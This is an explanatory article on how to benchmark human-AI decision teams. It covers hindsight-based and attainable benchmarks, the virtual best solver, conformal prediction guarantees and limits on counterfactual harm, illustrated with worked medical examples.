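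A radiologist and a program that look at the same mammogram share much of their evidence, so there is less reason to move their combined prediction further from 50%. There is more reason to do so when a doctor has examined the patient and has information the program lacks. In a mathematical model of forecasters with different information, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that a small move away from 50% is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to worsen it, but improvement is not guaranteed.

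Pushing a combined prediction far beyond its inputs can worsen the overall score. Ferrario simulated pairs of predictors and multiplied their averaged log-odds by up to 20. Scores tended to be higher when more of the combined predictions were closer to the truth than both inputs, but under log loss a few confident errors could cancel many gains. For example, with inputs of 0.7 and 0.6 and a multiplier of 10, the combined probability is 99.8%, and one wrong answer increases the loss by as much as about 15 right answers reduce it.

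### A pass mark or a measure of shortfall

Ferrario concludes that if the case-level benchmark is the right standard for some high-stakes work, many common ways of combining human and AI probabilities can't achieve complementarity in that work, and researchers need to change how they study complementarity in classification tasks.

This follows if complementarity means scoring above zero, but that is a strange threshold for yes-or-no decisions. A hospital whose radiologists always know when to trust the software would never give a patient a worse decision than the best one available, yet it would fail unless its radiologists also corrected errors they share with the software. A hospital whose radiologists settle disagreements with the software by tossing a coin may fail too. The size of the shortfall distinguishes the two hospitals, which is a good reason to use the case-level benchmark to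 measure how much a team loses by choosing badly, with a target of zero.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a majority vote of people was right on 49.9% of 952 test items, the AI on 68.9% and a hybrid of the two on 69.3%. Choosing correctly between the people's answer and the AI's on every item would have reached 77.8%. The hybrid passes the average-level test, but it captured only 4.7% of the possible gain over the AI alone. The AI's confidence provided some information for choosing between them, averaging 0.65 on the items that only the people got right and 0.77 on those that only the AI got right.

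*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) also treats perfect selection as a ceiling, here for pairs of language models. Pooling their answers can exceed this ceiling only by correcting errors that both models made, and the paper finds that such corrections contribute almost nothing in practice. Corrections contributed more in the clinical data, but not enough to make up for bad choices. In the colorectal dataset, clinicians corrected 245 shared errors but gave a wrong final answer 964 times when they or the AI had been right at first. Reporting both counts is more useful than reporting only the net score, because they call for different remedies.

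The two readings partly agree. Ferrario accepts that appropriate reliance can be valuable, though he doesn't call it complementarity. His results also give researchers a reason to look beyond selection. For instance, they could test whether re-examining cases where the person and the AI agree would correct more errors than it creates.

It is less clear how far the classification theorem applies to people. A doctor who estimates the chance of cancer at 60%, and then learns that a program using different evidence estimates it at 70%, might reasonably settle on 78%, which is higher than both. The theorem covers averaging formulas and people who behave like them, and Ferrario's paper has no data on how often people do. Experiments could measure this by recording each person's probability before and after the AI's advice, along with the AI's own probability.

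## Hindsight, chance and missing data in case-level comparison

The main objection to the case-level benchmark is that it gives credit for luck. The argument has five steps:

1. On each case, the benchmark uses whichever prediction turned out to have the lower loss.
2. Finding that prediction requires the ground truth.
3. The person making the decision doesn't have the ground truth. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, anyone who had it would have no use for the AI's prediction.
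4. Some predictions are right by luck, meaning that nothing known at the time could have marked them out as the ones to follow.
5. The benchmark counts these lucky predictions too. It may therefore be out of reach of every possible decision-maker, and a team that falls short of it may have done nothing wrong.

The first three steps follow from the definition, so the strength of the objection depends on how common luck is. A fracture is already there when the radiologist reads the X-ray, and a careful reader may be able to see it. Whether a patient will return to hospital within a month depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

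### How far luck can raise the benchmark

Suppose two people guess the result of a coin toss by tossing coins of their own. Each is right half the time, and both are wrong a quarter of the time, so at least one is right 75% of the time. With three guessers the figure is 87.5%, and with ten it is 99.9%. But no way of combining the guesses is right more than 50% of the time.

Luck also matters when the predictions are good. Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 80% of cases, their errors are unrelated, and the correct answer is "yes" as often as "no". Out of 100 cases, on average, both are right on 64 and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 32, and each is right on 16 of those, so at least one is right on 96 cases.

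A rule based only on the two answers can get at most about 80 cases right, the same as the person or the AI alone and 16 short of the case-level benchmark of 96. When the two answers agree, the best rule accepts the shared answer, which is right 64 times. In the 32 cases where they disagree, neither answer is more likely to be right, so any choice is right about 16 times. The second opinion is still useful because it separates the cases where the answer is 94% reliable from those where it is only 50% reliable.

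### The attainable benchmark

A fairer comparison uses only what is known when the decision is made. The attainable benchmark is the lowest expected loss of any rule that uses only this information. If V stands for the information, Y for the truth and d for a decision rule, the attainable benchmark is

B = the minimum, over all rules d, of E[loss(Y, d(V))]

where E means the expected value. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define it as the result of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each outcome is, given the information, and always makes the best choice. They illustrate this with an umbrella. Getting wet costs 100 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 50, so it is worth carrying one if the chance of rain is above one in three. On a day with a 40% chance of rain, taking the umbrella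 is the right decision. It will still look like a mistake in hindsight 60% of the time.

The attainable benchmark splits the team's distance from the case-level benchmark into two parts. With T as the team's average loss and M as the case-level benchmark,

T − M = (T − B) + (B − M)

Better use of the available information could remove T − B, but only hindsight could remove B − M. Suppose, in the example above, that half of the 32 disagreements involve images from an old scanner that the software handles badly. On those 16 cases the person is right 12 times and the AI 4 times, and on the other 16 the AI is right 12 times and the person 4 times. A rule that follows the person on images from the old scanner and the AI on the rest is right on 64 + 12 + 12 = 88 cases. If the real team is right on 84, it is 12 cases short of the case-level benchmark of 96. Using the scanner information would recover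 4 of those cases, and the other 8 could be recovered only with hindsight.

The second part can also be negative. When the average of the two estimates tends to be more accurate than either one, as with the tumour measurements, the attainable benchmark can be harder to beat than the case-level one.

Evaluators have to estimate B, since nobody can observe an ideal decision-maker. Guo and colleagues train a statistical model on past cases to predict the truth from the available information, then calculate how well the best decisions based on its predictions would have done. Evaluators will mistake avoidable errors for bad luck if the model misses useful clues, and bad luck for avoidable errors if it has memorised its training data. To detect memorisation, they need to test the model on cases it was not trained on.

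Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake. They measured how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from each set of answers, as a share of the gain possible from all the recorded information. The AI's predictions gave about 65% of that gain, people's own judgements about 15%, and the final judgements of people who had seen the AI's prediction about 30%. Much of the last group's shortfall therefore came from poor use of information they already had.

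Researchers can also use the method to identify which AI system could add the most to people's own judgment. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI systems. The two systems were about equally accurate, but one used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't make sense of them. In theory, this system could reduce the error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own estimates, compared with 2.0 for the other. In practice, people gained little of this advantage, as the two systems reduced their errors by 6.2 and 6.0 points. The reduction was 6.9 points when an explanation also highlighted where the system with more to add had information that people lacked.

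### Cases that look alike to an algorithm

A person can improve on an algorithm only by telling apart cases that the algorithm treats as the same. Alur, Raghavan and Shah test for this in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* by looking for groups of cases within which no algorithm of a given type can predict the outcome much better than chance. If an expert's judgement still correlates with the outcome within such a group, the expert adds something that those algorithms lack. The groups can be identified before the outcomes are known, so a hospital could use them to decide when to ask for a human opinion.

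Alur and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays to compare three radiologists with eight algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But in 148 cases (29.6%), all eight algorithms flagged the patient, and the radiologists correctly cleared some of these patients. The researchers conclude that the radiologists did better than every algorithm in this group, as measured by how closely the answers tracked the truth.

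The same group also shows how large the hindsight problem can be. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist cleared 35 patients, of whom 18 had no collapsed lung and 17 did.

| Way of deciding the 148 cases | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Follow the algorithms | 106 |
| Follow the first radiologist | 107 |
| Pick the right answer in hindsight whenever either had it | 124 |

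In hindsight, the radiologist could have corrected 18 of the algorithms' errors. But someone who knew only the algorithms' answer and the radiologist's, and followed the radiologist, would also miss 17 ill patients, for a net gain of one correct case. The radiologist's opinion still helps to estimate risk. Without it, each of these patients has a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. With it, the chance is 79% for those the radiologist flags and 49% for those the radiologist clears. At 49%, another test makes more sense than sending the patient home.

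These figures describe one radiologist's yes-or-no answers, based on the X-ray alone. A doctor who had examined the patient, or who also said how confident they were, might provide enough information to close more of the gap.

### The virtual best solver

Computer scientists have long used the same two benchmarks to compare programs. Several programs may solve the same kind of logic problem, each fast on some problems and slow on others. The single best solver is the program with the best average performance. The virtual best solver is an imaginary program that uses the best available program for each problem. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) describes competitions that scored methods for choosing between programs by how much of the gap between these two benchmarks each method closed.

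In *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown found a flaw in the usual way of calculating the virtual best solver. Many solvers make random choices, so their running times vary, but researchers usually ran each solver once per problem and used the fastest run as the virtual best solver's time. Suppose the solvers are 20 copies of one program that takes 700 seconds on average. If the running times follow an exponential distribution, as is typical of such programs, the fastest of the 20 runs takes 35 seconds on average. The virtual best solver then looks 20 times faster than the single best solver, even though all the solvers are identical.

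Their remedy is to run each program many times, find the one with the best average on each problem, and score that program on its typical performance. They tested it on 21 randomized programs and 50 problems, running each program 50 times per problem. The single best solver's average time, including heavy penalties for unsolved problems, was 21,350 seconds. The virtual best solver's was 5,961 seconds by the usual calculation and 8,367 by the corrected one, so about 15% of the apparent gap between the two solvers was due to luck.

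The same problem arises in research on sending each question to the most suitable language model. In one set of tests in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the best single model was right 96.13% of the time. Choosing the model with the highest success rate on each problem, estimated from 30 attempts, raised this to 97.40%. Counting a problem as solved if any model happened to get it right added 0.59 points, which no choice of a single model for each problem could capture. With only one recorded attempt per model, the apparent ceiling could have been between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which attempt was kept.

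The 2026 paper *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* uses a stricter test, counting a method as right on a question only if it succeeds in two independent attempts. The paper acknowledges that this is too harsh on methods that are good but variable. For the two people guessing a coin toss, the test would give a ceiling of about 44%, slightly below the 50% they can achieve.

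Ferrario's definition of the case-level benchmark represents each member as a fixed rule that gives the same prediction for the same case every time. Real radiologists may read a borderline scan differently on different days. Repeated readings would show how much of their success was due to this kind of luck, but they can't remove luck in the outcome itself. If ten similar patients each have a 30% chance of returning to hospital, about three will return, and a prediction of "yes" will be right for those three however often the doctor or the software repeats it.

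### Counting patients or weighing consequences

Medical statisticians have a related dispute about how to judge a new method of predicting risk. The net reclassification index takes the share of ill patients whom the new method moves to a higher risk category minus the share it moves to a lower one, and adds the share of healthy patients it moves down minus the share it moves up. Net benefit instead counts the ill patients who would be treated and subtracts the healthy patients who would be too, weighted by how much harm unnecessary treatment does.

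The index and the change in net benefit can disagree. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients are ill. A new method moves 10 ill patients and 45 healthy ones into the group that gets treatment, and nobody out of it. The index is 10% of the ill minus 5% of the healthy, or +5 percentage points, which looks like an improvement. If doctors treat anyone with a risk above 20%, they accept up to four unnecessary treatments for each ill patient treated, so each unnecessary treatment counts a quarter as much as a missed patient. The change in net benefit is then 10 − 45/4 = −1.25 per 1,000 patients, so the new method does slightly more harm than good.

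The index adds percentages from two groups of very different sizes, and it does not account for how much harm each kind of error does. A count of the cases on which a team fell short also leaves out harm. Weighting each shortfall by its consequences would fix that, but teams would still get credit for luck.

### When the two answers come from different patients

The case-level benchmark needs the unaided person's answer and the AI's answer on the same case. Many studies have only one of these for each patient. Suppose one group of patients shows that doctors alone are right 80% of the time, a second shows that the AI alone is right 85% of the time, and a third shows that doctors using the AI are right 90% of the time. The average-level score is +0.05. The case-level score depends on how often the doctors and the AI are wrong about the same patients, which the three groups can't show:

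| How the errors overlap | At least one right | Case-level score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors are wrong whenever the AI is wrong | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| The errors are unrelated | 0.97 | −0.07 |
| They are never wrong about the same patient | 1.00 | −0.10 |

Recruiting more patients would make the three accuracy figures more precise, but it wouldn't narrow this range. It also isn't safe to assume that the errors are unrelated. In the colorectal data that Campagner and colleagues analyse, the clinicians' first diagnosis was right in 77% of cases and the AI's in 73%. If their errors were unrelated, at least one of the two would have been right in 94% of cases, but in the paired records at least one was right in only 87%.

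Researchers can fill in some of the missing data with little extra work by running the software on the patients whose doctors worked without it and keeping the results hidden from those doctors. They then have both the doctor's answer and the software's for each of these patients, and can use them to estimate the case-level benchmark. If the trial assigned patients to the groups at random, researchers can compare that benchmark with the results of the doctors who used the software.

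But this gives only an average, which doesn't show how many patients got a wrong decision with the AI that their doctor alone would have got right. If accuracy is 80% without the AI and 90% with it, the share of such patients could be anything from zero to 10%. Baek and colleagues had the same problem in their stock-ordering game, where they could calculate only the minimum share of players who gained.

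### Two answers from the same person

Researchers can learn more if they have each person's answer to the same case with and without the AI. In a crossover reading study, radiologists read the same scans twice, once with the AI and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. Half start with the AI and half without it, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally.

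In a user study in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), nine clinicians analysed five cases with an AI system and then five without it, and seven did the reverse. Balancing the order in this way supports a comparison of averages, but a case-level comparison also requires the same clinicians to see the same cases under both conditions.

Crossover studies must also account for people's inconsistency. Suppose a radiologist has a 70% chance of being right on each reading of a difficult scan, and the AI has no influence on her. She will be right alone and wrong with the AI on 21% of such scans (0.7 × 0.3), and the reverse will happen equally often. The first group would look like harm from the AI and the second like benefit, though both are due to chance. Having radiologists read some scans twice without the AI would show how often their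 answers change by chance.

In a human-first study, as in Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical datasets, the person answers before seeing the AI's prediction. Researchers get the first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision for each case in one sitting, and the AI's prediction can't have influenced the first answer. The weakness is anchoring, the tendency to stick with an answer after committing to it. A clinician who would have accepted the AI's advice at first may reject it after writing down a different diagnosis. People who know that help is coming may also put less effort into their first answer.

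Anchoring is hard to measure when clinicians always answer before seeing the AI's prediction. In the ulcerative colitis data, clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept the wrong answer 345 times and switched to the AI's right answer 174 times. Those who kept it may have been anchored, or they may have had reasons to doubt the AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would need one comparison group that sees the AI's prediction from the start and another that reconsiders its first answer without AI, because a second look may improve a diagnosis by itself.

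Human-first results are most relevant to a hospital where radiologists will record their own reading before they see the software's result. If the result will be on the screen from the start, a crossover study is closer to real use.

### When the truth is uncertain

Errors in the ground truth affect the two benchmarks differently. When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must match the recorded answer. The case-level benchmark therefore counts every disagreement as a success, even if the recorded answers are wrong or random. The team's decision counts as a success only if it matches the record, so a team that chose the correct answer in every disagreement would still appear to fall short on 10% of them if 10% of the records were wrong.

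The source of the ground truth can also favour one side. In the collapsed-lung study, it was the majority vote of five radiologists, and the radiologists being tested may share some of their habits. If both groups tend to overlook the same sign, an algorithm that detects it will be marked wrong. Guo and colleagues avoided this in a separate analysis of chest X-rays by using blood tests for heart problems as the ground truth. They found that the AI models and the radiologists' reports each contained information the other lacked. But a blood test may not measure exactly what the radiologist was looking for.

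Sometimes part of the data has no ground truth. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for instance, no one can observe whether the defendant would have returned to court. If the cases with missing outcomes are also the ones on which the person and the AI disagree most, the remaining cases provide little evidence of how well either would have done.

### What a hindsight benchmark is still good for

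The hindsight objection refutes the claim that a team should always match the best available prediction. The case-level benchmark is still useful, because a team can make better choices between two answers only if at least one is sometimes right when the other is wrong. Cameron and colleagues similarly suggest using the gap between the single best and virtual best solvers to indicate whether a method for choosing between programs is worth investigating.

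The size of the gap doesn't show how much of it can be recovered. Cameron and colleagues cite results in which the best methods for choosing programs closed 95% of the gap on one set of random logic problems and 26% on another. According to *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a large gain requires programs with different strengths, and clues about which program suits each problem that are both informative and quick to compute. The case-level benchmark measures only whether the programs have different strengths.

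A hospital can look for a pattern in its errors by collecting the cases where its final decision was wrong although the radiologist or the software had been right. If most of them came from one scanner or one group of patients, the hospital can test that possible clue on new cases. If no clue holds up, either the errors were bad luck or the records are missing something important. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports a similar result with language models. It found that 21 methods for sending questions to the right model all levelled off far below the score possible if the best model for each question were known in hindsight, and more training data helped only a little. The paper suggests letting the models start on a question before choosing between them, since the wording alone may not show which one will do badly. A hospital could similarly record more before the decision, such as the radiologist's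 confidence or what the patient reported, and check whether it predicts who will be right.

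## What can be guaranteed for a case, a group or a share of cases

The two benchmarks describe cases whose outcomes are already known. A hospital about to introduce AI support may also want to promise something about future patients. The table lists four promises it could consider. A "bad decision" here is a shortfall on a yes-or-no question, meaning that the final decision is wrong even though the doctor or the AI was right.

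| Promise | What it means | Can past cases support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Casewise | No patient gets a bad decision | No, as long as outcomes are uncertain |
| Conditional | For every combination of patient features, at most 5% get a bad decision | Only with further assumptions about the data |
| Group | In each group that the hospital names beforehand, at most 5% get a bad decision | Yes, with enough cases from each group |
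| Marginal | At most 5% of all patients get a bad decision | Yes, if future patients resemble past ones |

### Why no team can rule out a shortfall

Some outcomes depend partly on chance, so a team choosing between two conflicting predictions can't always tell which will be right. Better information makes such cases rarer, but a team can guarantee zero shortfalls only if its members never disagree or it always knows for certain which of them is right.

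For numerical estimates, including probabilities, a team can at least limit how much worse its combined estimate is than the better of the two individual estimates. The average of the tumour measurements of 8 mm and 12 mm is at most 2 mm further from the truth than the closer measurement, whatever the true width is. If the doctor's probability is 0.7 and the AI's is 0.6, a combined probability of 0.635 has a squared loss at most 0.043 higher than that of the better of the two probabilities, whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

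In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to operate, every shortfall is exactly 1. The only limit a team could be sure to keep is therefore 1, which guarantees nothing because no shortfall can be larger.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to make a marginal promise about an AI system's output. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the truth at a rate that the user chooses. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version for numerical predictions. For a diagnosis, it works like this:

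1. Train a model on one part of the past records. The model gives each possible diagnosis a probability.
2. Take patients whom the model has not seen and whose true diagnoses are known, say 99 of them. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 95% rate, multiply 0.95 by the number of patients plus one, which gives 95, and take the 95th score as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.9.
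4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.9 or less, which means a probability of at least 10%. If the model gives pneumonia 60%, bronchitis 25%, heart failure 11% and a blood clot 4%, the list contains the first three.

The method works because the new patient is interchangeable with the 99 others in the ranking, so the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the list contains the true diagnosis. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model produces longer lists.

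It requires new patients to resemble the ones in step 2, and they may not. Kelly and colleagues set the cut-off for mammography software on older scans, and the software then flagged far too many women at two London services.

A marginal rate of 95% can also hide large differences between patients. The lists might contain the truth for 98% of patients in nine-tenths of the population and for only 68% in the remaining tenth, since 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. Barber and colleagues point out that the rate could even be 0% for patients under 25, provided that the rate for older patients is high enough to compensate. This is possible if the under-25s are no more than 5% of all patients. A doctor treating a 20-year-old could not then tell from the screen that the lists never contain the truth for patients of that age.

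### Promises for each patient's exact features

Patients would reasonably prefer a guarantee that holds for people like themselves. Statisticians call this conditional coverage, which requires the list to contain the correct answer 95% of the time for every combination of age, symptoms, test results and other characteristics.

A method can guarantee every patient a 95% chance that its list of diagnoses includes the correct one and still be useless. For example, it could list every possible diagnosis with 95% probability and none otherwise, which would tell patients nothing about their condition.

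Barber and colleagues restate a proof, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that useful methods can't do the same without assumptions about the data. It concerns numerical outcomes, such as how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, for which the method gives a range. The idea is as follows:

1. Features such as weight and blood chemistry vary continuously, so practically no past patient matches the new one exactly.
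2. Past records therefore can't exclude the possibility that patients with exactly her features respond quite differently from everyone close to her.
3. The promise must hold even if that is so. The method has to give her a range wide enough for any response.
4. The same argument applies to almost every other patient, so the ranges are infinitely long on average.

The proof doesn't apply to features with only a few possible values, such as sex or age band, because many past patients then match the new one. It also doesn't apply if we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, because their outcomes are then good evidence about the new patient's. Under that assumption, some methods get closer to the promised rate as the records grow. The assumption is often sensible in medicine, but it comes from medical knowledge, and the records alone can't confirm it for every patient.

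The same obstacle arises for bad decisions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the conditional mean, the average outcome among people with the same features. For a yes-or-no event, such as a bad decision, that average is the event's probability. A hospital that takes all of a patient's features into account therefore can't put a useful limit on her chance of a bad decision using only past records and no further assumptions.

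Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, which ignores very small groups. For example, the rate might have to be 95% in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however anyone defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% overall. The method then fails for 0.5% of patients, and even if all of them belonged to one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it.

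Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better than this crude one. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% range is about 43% wider than a 95% range. Protecting every group that makes up at least 1% of patients requires an overall rate of 99.95%, which makes the ranges about 78% wider than at 95%. The ranges widen more when extreme outcomes are more common. The method also needs more data, because a 99.5% cut-off requires at least 199 patients in step 2 and a 99.95% cut-off requires at least 1,999.

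### Promises for named groups

The problem is much easier if the hospital names the groups beforehand. It can then carry out steps 2 and 3 separately for each group, giving each its own cut-off. In the earlier example, the tenth of patients with the 68% rate would get longer lists, and the others, with the 98% rate, could have slightly shorter ones. Both groups would then have the promised rate of 95%.

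Each group needs at least 19 patients in step 2 for a 95% cut-off, and many more for a stable one. This becomes a problem when there are many groups. Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups and ten hospital sites make 400 combinations, so 4,000 patients would give an average of ten in each. Most groups would then have fewer than 19 patients, and the only safe list for them would be one that includes every diagnosis.

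A hospital might instead name overlapping groups, such as women, people over 70 and patients at one site. Separate guarantees for women and for people over 70 don't protect women over 70, who could do badly while younger women and older men do well. To protect women over 70, the hospital has to name them as a group too.

When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a cut-off for every sufficiently large group a patient belongs to and use the most cautious one. The guarantee holds in all these groups, but adding a group can lengthen a patient's list and never shortens it.

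They measure the richness of a collection of groups by the largest number of patients from whom it could pick out every possible subset. They also show that the ranges stay close to the best possible for a method of this kind as long as this number is small compared with the number of records in the smallest group. Once the number exceeds about twice the number of past patients, naming the groups has no advantage over the crude method.

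### Counterfactual harm

A list that nearly always contains the correct answer can still make a doctor's decisions worse. Counterfactual harm occurs when a person decides a case wrongly with AI support but would have decided it correctly without it.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

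| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with treatment | 80 | 80 |
| Saved by treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Killed by treatment, would have lived without it | 0 | 10 |
| Net gain over no treatment | 30 | 30 |

Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never harms anyone. A decision rule based only on survival would rate it equal to the alternative. The researchers suggest giving harm extra weight, so that one death caused by treatment counts for more than one life saved.

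AI support causes counterfactual harm when the outcome is worse than it would have been had the person decided without the AI, so harm is only one kind of shortfall. A team also falls short when the person was wrong, the AI was right and the final decision was still wrong, but the patient is then no worse off than without the AI. In Hemmer and colleagues' 25-case example, at least five of the team's seven shortfalls were cases of counterfactual harm.

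### Limiting how often the AI does harm

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give a person a short list of possible answers and require them to choose from it. This can improve accuracy, because the person doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI. But if the right answer isn't on the list, someone who would have chosen it without the system will get the case wrong.

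Their method limits how often this happens. It needs past cases that record both the unaided person's answer and the right answer, so researchers can estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. For each possible list length, they count the past cases where the person was right alone but the list would have left out the right answer. They add one to the count, divide by the number of cases plus one, and keep only the lengths for which the result is within the chosen limit. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, the count can be at most nine.

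This count captures all the harm only if a person who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list that still contained it. Straitouri and colleagues call this assumption counterfactual monotonicity. No experiment can check it, because the same person cannot answer the same question for the first time with both lists.

They also consider a weaker assumption that experiments can check: on average, people are right at least as often when the list is shorter and still contains the correct answer. The shorter list may then mislead some people, as long as it helps at least as many. Only people who would be wrong on their own can be helped, so the number misled cannot exceed the number of such people.

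As an invented example, suppose that in 10 of 1,000 cases the person was right without the list but the list omitted the correct answer, and in 200 the person was wrong without the list but the list contained it. The harm is 1% under the stronger assumption but could be from 1% to 21% under the weaker one. Straitouri and colleagues found that this gap was often large in their data too.

The researchers tested the method on people labelling blurry photographs with one of 16 categories. In one dataset, 145 people had worked without lists of suggested categories, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how accurate they would have been with them. In another, 2,751 people had chosen from such lists. The method usually kept harm within the limit, but every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm. A limit of 1% ruled out the settings that gave the highest accuracy.

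A hospital that adopted such a limit would therefore give up some correct decisions to avoid causing some wrong ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to cause an error than to fail to prevent one. The experiments don't establish how large the trade would be in medicine, and the main ones rely on the untestable assumption to calculate harm.

### Separate limits for harm and missed help

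Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extend the idea to conversations. The person proposes a set of possible answers, the AI replies with its own set, and they continue until the person stops. The user sets limits on two kinds of error:

- **Harm:** the person's set contains the truth but the AI's set leaves it out.
- **Missed help:** the person's set lacks the truth and the AI's set fails to supply it. The paper calls this a complementarity error, though it involves neither the average-level nor the case-level benchmark.

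The system uses one cut-off for answers that the person has proposed and another for answers that the person hasn't. After each case, once the truth is known, it loosens a cut-off if the corresponding error occurred and tightens it slightly if not. If ε is the target error rate, η is the size of the adjustment and T is the number of cases so far, the observed error rate is at most

ε + (1 + η)/(ηT)

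With a target of 5% and an adjustment size of 0.1, the guaranteed limit is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. Unlike the conformal method above, this one keeps its guarantee even if future cases don't resemble past ones or people change how they respond to the AI. But it requires learning the correct answer after every case, which may take years in breast screening.

Noorani and colleagues first simulated diagnosis with invented patients. They used one language model as the doctor and another as the assistant, and gave each different evidence. Both error rates settled near their targets. When the researchers allowed more harm in the assistant's sets, the simulated doctor gave up correct diagnoses more often.

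They then ran an experiment in which 50 people each completed 20 trials. Participants saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI system that had analysed a degraded copy of the picture then showed them its own set of numbers. Participants looked at the picture for another half-second, revised their range, saw the AI's updated set and gave a final answer.

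The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the system. In the version with targets of 5% for harm and 50% for missed help, people whose range contained the right number dropped it 5.1% of the time when the AI's set included it and 35.3% of the time when the set left it out. In a version with a looser harm target of 30%, people whose range lacked the right number found it 35.8% of the time when the AI's set included it and 6.4% of the time when the set left it out.

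Difficulty may explain part of these differences, since a picture that misleads the AI may also be hard for people. The comparison between versions is more convincing because assignment was random. People gave up right answers more often with the looser harm target, and they recovered from errors more often with a stricter target for missed help.

The mathematical limits apply only to the AI's sets of answers. People sometimes dropped a correct answer that the set included, and they usually kept a correct answer that it left out, so a hospital would have to measure the error rate of the final decisions separately.

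Both methods count events in single cases but limit only their average frequency. With a 1% limit on harm, 1,000 out of 100,000 patients could get a wrong decision when their doctor, working alone, would have made the right one. Those patients could all belong to the same group, a risk that Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge.

### Promises about average accuracy

A hospital might accept a guarantee that holds only on average, for instance that doctors with AI support will be at least as accurate as doctors alone, but even this is hard to give in advance.

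Peng and colleagues consider a doctor and an AI system that both give calibrated probabilities, and any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. They require only that the rule never be less accurate than the less accurate of the two, whatever the patients are like. Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that a rule can meet this requirement only if it always follows the doctor or always follows the AI system, except possibly when the other is completely certain.

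The following example, adapted from their proof, shows what can go wrong if we simply average the probabilities and decide "ill" when the average is above 50%.

| Number of patients | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 100% | 90% | Ill |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | 90% | Ill |
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 62.5% | Ill |
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 62.5% | Ill |
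| 3 | 80% | 25% | 52.5% | Healthy |
| 3 | 25% | 80% | 52.5% | Healthy |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. For example, the doctor gives 15 patients a probability of 80%, and 12 of them are ill. Each alone is right about 28 of the 32 patients. Their average is right about only 26, because it gives the wrong answer for all six patients in the last two rows.

The doctor's 80% is reliable across all patients who receive that estimate, but not among those to whom the AI gives 25%. Calibration describes the doctor's and the AI's probabilities separately, but combining them well depends on how often the outcome occurs among patients who receive a particular pair of estimates.

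A hospital with records of both could learn this. In the example, a rule that decides "healthy" whenever the probabilities are 80% and 25% would be right about all 32 patients. The theorem therefore rules out guarantees that rely on calibration alone. It still allows rules that learn from joint records and rules that rely on the two members making independent errors.

The exception for certainty suggests another arrangement, in which one member decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Strictly, the second member must be certain, so 95% confidence isn't enough. Peng and colleagues also note that the theorem depends on measuring performance by counting right and wrong decisions. If performance is measured by squared loss instead, averaging the two members' probabilities is never worse than relying on the worse member.

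For numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, Byun and Wilder work out exactly how much shared error their guarantee of a gain over the person alone can tolerate. Once the person's estimates have been adjusted to be right on average, the gain is certain only if

γ < δ × v

Here δ is the smallest plausible covariance (a measure of how closely two quantities move together) between the AI's estimates and the truth, γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's errors, and v is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. δ must be more than four times γ if v is a quarter, but only more than twice γ if v is a half.

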